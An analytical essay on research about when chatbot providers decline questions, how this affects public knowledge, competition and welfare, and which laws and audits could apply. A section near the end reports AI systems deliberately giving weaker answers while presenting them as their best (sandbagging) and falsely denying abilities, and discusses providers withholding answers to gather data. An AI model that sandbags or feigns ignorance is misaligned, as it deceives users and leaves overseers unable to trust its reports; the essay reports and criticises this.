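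These figures count against a simple version of the theory, which predicts that the firm with the most users will pull further ahead in a market that is tipping. Prüfer and Schottmüller also describe "connected markets", in which data from one business lower the cost of improving another. This could partly explain Gemini's rise, since Google already had decades of search data. Claude's rise is harder to explain this way because Anthropic had no such business.

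Business spending is also concentrated among a few providers. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, cite a 2025 survey in which three providers received 88% of US companies' spending on access to language models. One worry is that later models will all learn to write like the leading provider's models. Liu and Han did not see this happen in a small experiment, even when one model wrote 90% of the text that eight models trained on.

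A person whose question ChatGPT refuses can paste it into another chatbot within seconds, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain to refuse less. A provider can therefore have most of the market and still face strong competition for the questions it declines, as Kireyev and Vitorino's estimates for risky prompts suggest.

### Whether rivals would refuse different things

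Competition may push providers towards the same refusal policy, although it would protect users best if providers declined different questions, so that somebody refused by one could get an answer from another. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that choose which AI model to offer. In one example, users fall into two equally large groups, and two platforms choose different models because each model suits one group best. Average quality is 0.85, but it falls to 0.84 when a third model that is fairly good for everyone becomes available and both platforms switch to it.

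A large majority has a similar effect. Suppose one model beats every other for the biggest group of users, by at least as much as any two models differ for anyone else. Wei and colleagues' formula then implies that all platforms can settle on that model once the group makes up two thirds of users. Their model includes neither refusals nor training data, so it doesn't test Taitler and Ben-Porat's conjecture. But if most users want a chatbot that nearly always answers, rival companies could plausibly all provide one, and people who prefer an honest "I don't know" might have no provider that offers it.

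### What a dominant provider might do

A dominant provider has the strongest reason to invest in public knowledge, because it serves most of the people who will later benefit from a better model. Its users also have the fewest alternatives, so it can withhold answers for worse reasons.

In the two-round example, a provider harms users by sending everyone to a poor forum so that it can pass 80% of them in the next round. An equally good rival would have ruined this plan by serving users during the silence and taking about half of the market afterwards. For the same reason, competition prevents the useful three-round silence in the two-provider example.

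A dominant firm might not use the extra data well. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, a firm that has won the market largely stops improving. The simulations in *Competing Bandits* assume that a permanent monopolist would choose the simplest learning method, since its users have nowhere else to go. The firm that explored in those simulations was an incumbent that expected a rival to arrive.

Today's leading providers don't quite fit that description, because they already have rivals. If they decline questions about a new topic, they risk losing users immediately, and they must share whatever the forums produce with those rivals. They have a stronger incentive to explore privately, with users who are unlikely to leave. If a provider with 80% of sessions did decline questions about a new topic, its users would struggle to tell whether it was waiting for experts to discuss the topic in public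 or avoiding the computing cost of answers that earn it little.

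## Who should decide which questions go unanswered

A provider that chooses how many questions to answer based on its own revenue may not choose what is best for its users. In the ten-round example of selective response, revenue peaks with three silent rounds, while user welfare peaks with five. That gap is fairly small. Much larger failures occur in other models, where individually sensible choices leave everybody worse off.

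### When users would be better off without the chatbot

Braess's paradox is that adding a road to a network can make journeys longer. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat find a similar effect for chatbots. The provider they study answers everybody and chooses only when to pay to retrain its model on fresh data. Its answers go out of date between retrainings, and the forum loses value as people leave it for the chatbot.

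A simplified case shows how users can get stuck. Suppose an answer from a freshly trained chatbot is worth 3 and loses half its value each round, while the forum is worth 1 − p, where p is the share of users on the chatbot. Everyone starts on the chatbot and moves only if the forum was better in the previous round. Nobody moves, because an empty forum is worth nothing. The provider keeps all its users without ever retraining, and each user receives a total of about 6 over 20 rounds (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ...). Without the chatbot, everyone would have used the forum and received 1 a round, or 20 in total. A user who leaves the chatbot alone doesn't benefit, because the forum is useful only if others go back too.

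This doesn't happen in every market. In the paper's main numerical example, users respond more gradually to quality, so a provider loses some of them if it lets its answers become outdated. The provider earns the most by retraining in seven of the 20 rounds, and users do better than they would without AI.

The proposed remedy is a limit on the time between retrainings. The regulator calculates the lowest welfare users could receive between one retraining and the next, and compares it with the value of a full forum. If the regulator has no information on the chatbot's share of users, this test is too cautious to be useful. In the main example, the regulator would reject even a provider that retrained every round. If a survey put the share between 60% and 70% at the time of retraining, the guaranteed welfare over three rounds would be about 3.9, compared with 3 from a full forum, and the regulator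 could approve a three-round gap.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes a related conflict. Using AI makes sense for each person, but AI-written material then enters the training data and can make later models worse for everyone.

### When a more accurate system makes people worse off

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) bases its argument on the effort people put into learning. A doctor needs general knowledge of diseases and specific knowledge of the patient, and the specific knowledge is useless without the general. Working through a hard case adds to both. The doctor benefits mainly from understanding the patient, while the small addition to general knowledge benefits everyone. If an AI system gives accurate advice about the patient, the doctor has less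 reason to work through the case and so adds less to general medical knowledge.

In their model, X is the precision of general knowledge, which is high when little uncertainty remains. Learning adds to it each round, and changes in the world wear it down:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λ·I·eₜ) + Σ²,

where eₜ is each person's effort, I is the size of the community that pools what it learns, λ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort adds, and Σ² measures how fast the world changes. The AI system's advice has precision τ. It improves only specific knowledge, and people make less effort as τ rises.

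The table shows where one community settles in the long run, using illustrative numbers that are not from the paper. Welfare is the chance of getting both the general and the specific judgement right, minus the cost of effort. (Here λ = 1, I = 10, Σ² = 0.1 and effort costs e²/2. Specific knowledge starts at a precision of 1, and each unit of effort adds 1.)

| Precision of AI advice | General judgement right | Specific judgement right | Welfare |
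|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 72% | 0.662 |
| 1 | 89% | 85% | 0.753 |
| 2 | 82% | 92% | 0.757 |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 0.715 |
| 5 | 59% | 99% | 0.577 |

At a precision of 5, people almost always judge the specific case correctly but are still worse off than with no AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on what people initially know, long-run welfare peaks at a finite accuracy, which may be zero.

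General knowledge can disappear entirely, but a self-reinforcing collapse happens only if people cut their effort by more than about a third when the reward for it falls by 10%. In that case, a community whose knowledge drops below a tipping point keeps losing it. If AI advice is also accurate enough, every community keeps losing knowledge.

For this case, Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator add noise to the AI's advice. The regulator would suppress the advice completely until general knowledge recovered, then permanently cap its accuracy at the best level. The MIT Stone Center, which issued the paper, describes both phases as generally necessary, but according to the paper, a community with enough general knowledge can skip the first.

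Setting the cap would be risky. In very large communities where collapse is possible, the best precision is more than 80% of the level at which knowledge collapses. A regulator trying to prevent collapse would therefore cause it by setting the cap a quarter too high.

### What critics dispute

In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer shares the underlying worry that when AI makes knowledge easy to obtain, people have less reason to retrace the steps that produced it. The published criticism is mostly about how much follows from this.

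Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the paper presenting the model does not measure how sharply people reduce their effort when AI helps them. They expect this to vary, since licensing, liability and reputation keep doctors and lawyers learning. This is a good objection to predictions of collapse but a weaker one to the claim that welfare peaks. In the table's example, a 10% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by only 10%, yet high accuracy still does harm.

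They also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself, citing AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are available to every biologist. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model omits experienced people, who often teach and maintain knowledge as their main activity. Accurate AI advice for novices doesn't remove their reason to do so.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this. In an extension of the model, AI-generated data add to general knowledge at a fixed rate. Knowledge then never reaches zero, but it still falls as the AI's advice becomes more accurate. But they don't show that welfare still peaks, and it may not. Suppose that in the table's example, experts or AI systems add 0.5 units of general knowledge a round, about a quarter of what learning supplies without AI. Welfare rises to 0.82 at a precision of 2 and 0.84 at 5, then barely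 changes, so with these numbers there is no case for a cap.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model leaves out new skills that AI might create, and that people have predicted mental decline from new technologies since Socrates complained about writing. They doubt that anyone could enforce a cap, because no developer wants to make its own product worse and governments would have to agree on how to measure accuracy. They prefer better ways of pooling human knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that better pooling always raises welfare in their basic model, so both sides support the more practical remedy.

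### One round of enforced silence

For selective response, Taitler and Ben-Porat ask when a regulator could help users by making the provider decline questions for a single round. If the provider normally answers everyone who comes, welfare in a round is

s + p·(a − s),

where s is the value of the forum, a is the chatbot's accuracy and p is the share of users it answers. When the chatbot is worse than the forum, silence raises welfare in that round, because it stops people from choosing the worse service.

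After the silence, the provider has more data and gives better answers. These help the people who would have used the chatbot anyway, but they also attract people from the forum, who lose out if the chatbot is still worse. The two effects balance when β·(a − s) is about −1.28, where β is users' sensitivity to quality. The threshold is therefore

C = s − 1.28/β,

or 0.37 in the ten-round example. Below C, a slightly better chatbot makes users as a group worse off, and above C it makes them better off.

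One silent round is therefore certain to help users if the chatbot is currently worse than the forum and its quality would be above C in every later round in which it answers anyone. Taitler and Ben-Porat use a stricter threshold, B, for the current round, but give no formula for it. They meet the condition on later rounds by having the provider commit to staying silent whenever its quality is below C.

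The table applies the simpler conditions to the ten-round example. In each row the provider declines everything in one round and answers everyone in the other nine.

| Silent round | Accuracy if it had answered | Conditions met | Change in revenue | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | +0.2% | +0.1% |
| 2 | 0.26 | Yes | +1.9% | +0.7% |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | +5.7% | +2.7% |
| 4 | 0.54 | No | +2.2% | +4.0% |

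Silence in round 4 helps users the most, but it fails the test because the chatbot is already better than the forum. A regulator that relied on these conditions would do no harm in this example but would miss the best round for silence.

The provider can lose at most the revenue of the silent round, because silence never lowers its share of users in later rounds. In the example, that share rises. If the provider's revenue were proportional to its share of users, silence in round 3 would cost it 3.7% of its total revenue, less than the 8.6% that the round brings in.

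The paper also includes a formula for the change in revenue (Corollary 6.2), but the second term has the wrong sign because of an error in the last line of the proof. As printed, the formula implies that silence in round 3 reduces the provider's revenue by more than 5, although its total revenue is only 2.36 and it actually gains 0.13. With the sign corrected, the formula limits the provider's gain, here to 4.95, but does not limit its losses.

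### What the regulator would have to know

To apply the conditions directly, a regulator would need to know the chatbot's accuracy on the new topic, the value of the forum and how sensitive users are to quality. The regulator could measure accuracy if somebody already knew the right answers, but for a library released last week, often nobody does. It could estimate the forum's value from how many questions get a working answer and how quickly, but it would still have to decide what a late answer is worth.

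In the model, the chatbot and the forum each attract half of the users when they are equally good, and the chatbot attracts about 22% when its quality is exactly C, whatever the values of s and β. So the regulator could check that fewer than half of the people with questions on the topic now choose the chatbot, and that more than 22% would do so in later rounds. Market shares are easier to measure than quality, but people also choose a chatbot because it is convenient or out of habit, so a share of 60% wouldn't prove that it gave better answers than the forum.

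The regulator would also have to predict whether refused users would post their questions in public, which nobody has measured well. And it would have to act quickly. In the example, the chatbot overtakes the forum in round 4, so the regulator would have three rounds to notice the topic, gather evidence and issue an order, which isn't realistic for individual programming libraries.

Unlike a provider acting alone, a regulator can order every provider to refuse the same questions at the same time, so that none loses users to a rival. However, it would struggle to enforce the order on open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

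### Weaker answers and false claims of ignorance

Taitler and Ben-Porat count deliberately poor answers and claims of insufficient data as forms of silence. A provider that could have answered better and hides this deceives its users.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) allows Claude to decline to help but forbids it from presenting a deliberately weak answer as its best. It asks Claude to help as well as it can or to make clear where it isn't doing so, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response", in a passage that Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.

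OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to being open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, for example those made through system messages or because of local law. A policy of giving worse answers on new topics would presumably count as significant, so hiding it would conflict with that commitment.

Models don't always follow written rules. OpenAI tested how consistently its models follow the Model Spec and found 87% compliance for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes models that falsely deny their abilities. For instance, Claude 3 Sonnet could draw pictures with text characters, but often claimed it couldn't when it considered the subject harmful.

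A provider can also get around its own rules without changing how it trains the model. Anthropic used the system around Fable 5 to place hidden limits on the model's help with AI research, though it has since made them visible. Forethought argues that these limits steered Claude away from the behaviour its constitution describes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that researchers could never know whether a restriction had affected their request, although Anthropic already told users when it restricted answers in fields such as cybersecurity. Rules about honesty therefore need to cover the whole service, including filters and any switch to another model.

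Openly referring users to the forum avoids the deception. In the first three rounds of the ten-round example, a chatbot could truthfully tell users that the forum is likely to give them a better answer. By round 4, a provider that has stayed silent is more accurate than the forum, so an honest chatbot would have to say something like, "I can probably help, but asking in public would help other people too." A provider can therefore be honest about most of its early silence, but its silence in later rounds is harder to justify to the person asking.

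An open referral would probably work less well than complete silence, because some users would insist on an answer. Suppose that for three rounds half of the people who come to the chatbot follow its advice to post on the forum, and the other half get an answer anyway. With the rest of the example unchanged, revenue rises by 2.8% and welfare by 1.8%, compared with 7.9% and 3.8% when the provider answers nobody. Users as a group keep almost half of the benefit, and nobody has to go without an answer.

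In practice the comparison could favour openness more strongly, because users who believe a deliberately poor answer don't post at all. If providers falsely claimed ignorance, users would also have less reason to believe such claims when they were true.

### Who bears the cost of waiting

The welfare total in selective response adds up all rounds as if the same people had both the losses now and the gains later. Someone who asks about a software library tonight because their website is broken may never ask about it again. If the chatbot declines to answer, that person is worse off, while people who ask next month get the better answers.

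The model also leaves out urgency. In round 3 of the example, a chatbot answer is worth 0.44 and a forum answer 0.5, so a person who can wait gains 0.06 from a refusal. If a late answer is worth only 0.1 to someone with an urgent question, that person loses 0.34, which is more than five people who can wait gain in total.

The same problem is more serious in Acemoglu and colleagues' proposal. They judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so the welfare of people who live through the moratorium doesn't affect the result, however long the moratorium lasts. A policy could be optimal by that standard and still leave everyone alive at its start worse off.

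A referral would be harder to use for some people, including those who write little English or have had questions closed on a forum. Some of them may already receive more refusals than other users. A provider could reduce this unfairness by asking whether the user needs an answer now, and by never withholding help on health, safety or legal deadlines in order to collect data. Letting users decline the referral would protect them better than guessing who is in a hurry.

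### What existing law covers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), and ask a provider to restrict or withdraw one (Article 93). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

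These powers are strong, but the duties they enforce have little to do with which questions a model answers. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 makes providers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, so it arguably covers the loss of shared knowledge, but the Commission would have to read it very broadly to order a provider to answer more or fewer questions.

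Article 5 comes closer to covering hidden underperformance. It bans AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A false claim of ignorance about a dangerous drug interaction might meet that test, but one about a programming library rarely would.

Consumer law fits better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) prohibits false statements about a product's main characteristics and the omission of important information, when either is likely to change a consumer's decision about the product. A subscriber who pays for an upgrade because the provider has secretly weakened the cheaper version has a plausible complaint. The Digital Content Directive (2019/770) also requires a digital service to perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect, even if they provide personal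 data instead of money. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. All of these laws would normally allow an open refusal, unless the company had promised to answer.

Competition law matters if a dominant provider keeps valuable data to itself. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, but in *Bronner* (1998) the EU's Court of Justice set a high standard for making a company share what it owns. Rivals would have to show that they couldn't compete without the data, which is difficult when they have users and logs of their own. The Digital Markets Act (Regulation 2022/1925) goes further for search. Article 6(11) requires the largest search engines to give rivals anonymised data on queries and clicks, on fair terms, but it doesn't mention chatbots or refusals.

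If several providers agreed to decline questions on new topics, they would risk breaking Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts some agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The providers would have to prove that refusing jointly was necessary, which would be hard because they could instead pay experts or openly refer users elsewhere.

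### Disclosure, audits and data sharing

A disclosure rule would be the easiest to apply. Providers could tell users whenever a safeguard has weakened an answer or passed the question to another model. They could also publish how often they decline questions in each subject and why. Users could then look elsewhere, and researchers could see whether a subject was disappearing from the service. But detailed figures would help rivals find a provider's weaknesses and attackers find gaps in its safeguards, so reporting by broad category would be safer than reporting by individual topic.

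Disclosure relies on the provider's own account of its reasons. An independent auditor could check that account against the refusal logs. Suppose the auditor drew 400 refused prompts at random, had the system answer them privately, and judged 280 of the answers acceptable. The auditor would estimate that the system could have acceptably answered 70% of refused prompts, give or take 4.5 percentage points. A few hundred prompts are enough for an overall figure, though the auditor would need separate samples to compare subjects or groups of users.

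Refusal logs alone wouldn't reveal deliberately poor answers, because the system records them as answers. To find them, the auditor would have to run the same prompts with and without the provider's restrictions. Audits would expose private conversations, so the auditor would need to work inside the provider's systems or use prompts stripped of personal details. The expense of such an audit makes sense for a provider with most of the market, but much less for a small one whose users can easily leave.

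Requiring providers to share data would do more to change their incentives. It could stop a leading provider from pulling further ahead just because it has the most users. But a provider that had to give away everything it learned from cautious experiments would have less reason to run them. Requiring providers to publish only the questions their systems couldn't answer, without personal details, would avoid some of this problem and let forums and experts work on those questions.

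How data is shared also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a single global system that pools what people know with several local ones trained on nearby or specialised data. Replacing the local systems with the global one makes learning worse in at least one respect. A duty to share data would therefore be better if it supplied many specialised services than if it gathered everyone's data into a single dominant model.

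Letting providers decide which questions their models refuse is reasonable in many cases. A coding agent can often learn a new library by reading the manual and running code, and a regulator could easily choose the wrong topics to restrict. But this argument assumes users can tell when a provider is withholding help, and they can't when it deliberately gives them worse answers without saying so. The case for requiring providers to disclose what they withhold is therefore much stronger than the case for ordering them to refuse certain questions, which would take information that regulators don't have.

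### Restricting a whole field

Cryptography would be a hard test of these options. Suppose two leading AI companies find weaknesses in widely used encryption. They tell their government, restrict access to the findings, and add safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The companies would be declining questions to prevent harm, whereas the purpose of selective response is to get people to discuss the questions in public. Public discussion of a new attack could cause the very harm the companies want to prevent. The effect on their data could still be similar, because safeguards that also blocked harmless questions would leave the companies with fewer conversations showing where the filters were too strict.

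Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A programmer replacing an old encryption system may have to understand how somebody could break it. Slowing research would also be risky, because people in another country or laboratory might make the same discoveries.

Two companies would then be setting limits for a field that banks, hospitals and governments depend on. If they announced the safeguards, users would at least know that some refusals were deliberate. But the companies couldn't publish the exact rules without helping attackers, so outside cryptographers with confidential access would have to check whether the filters also blocked ordinary defensive work.
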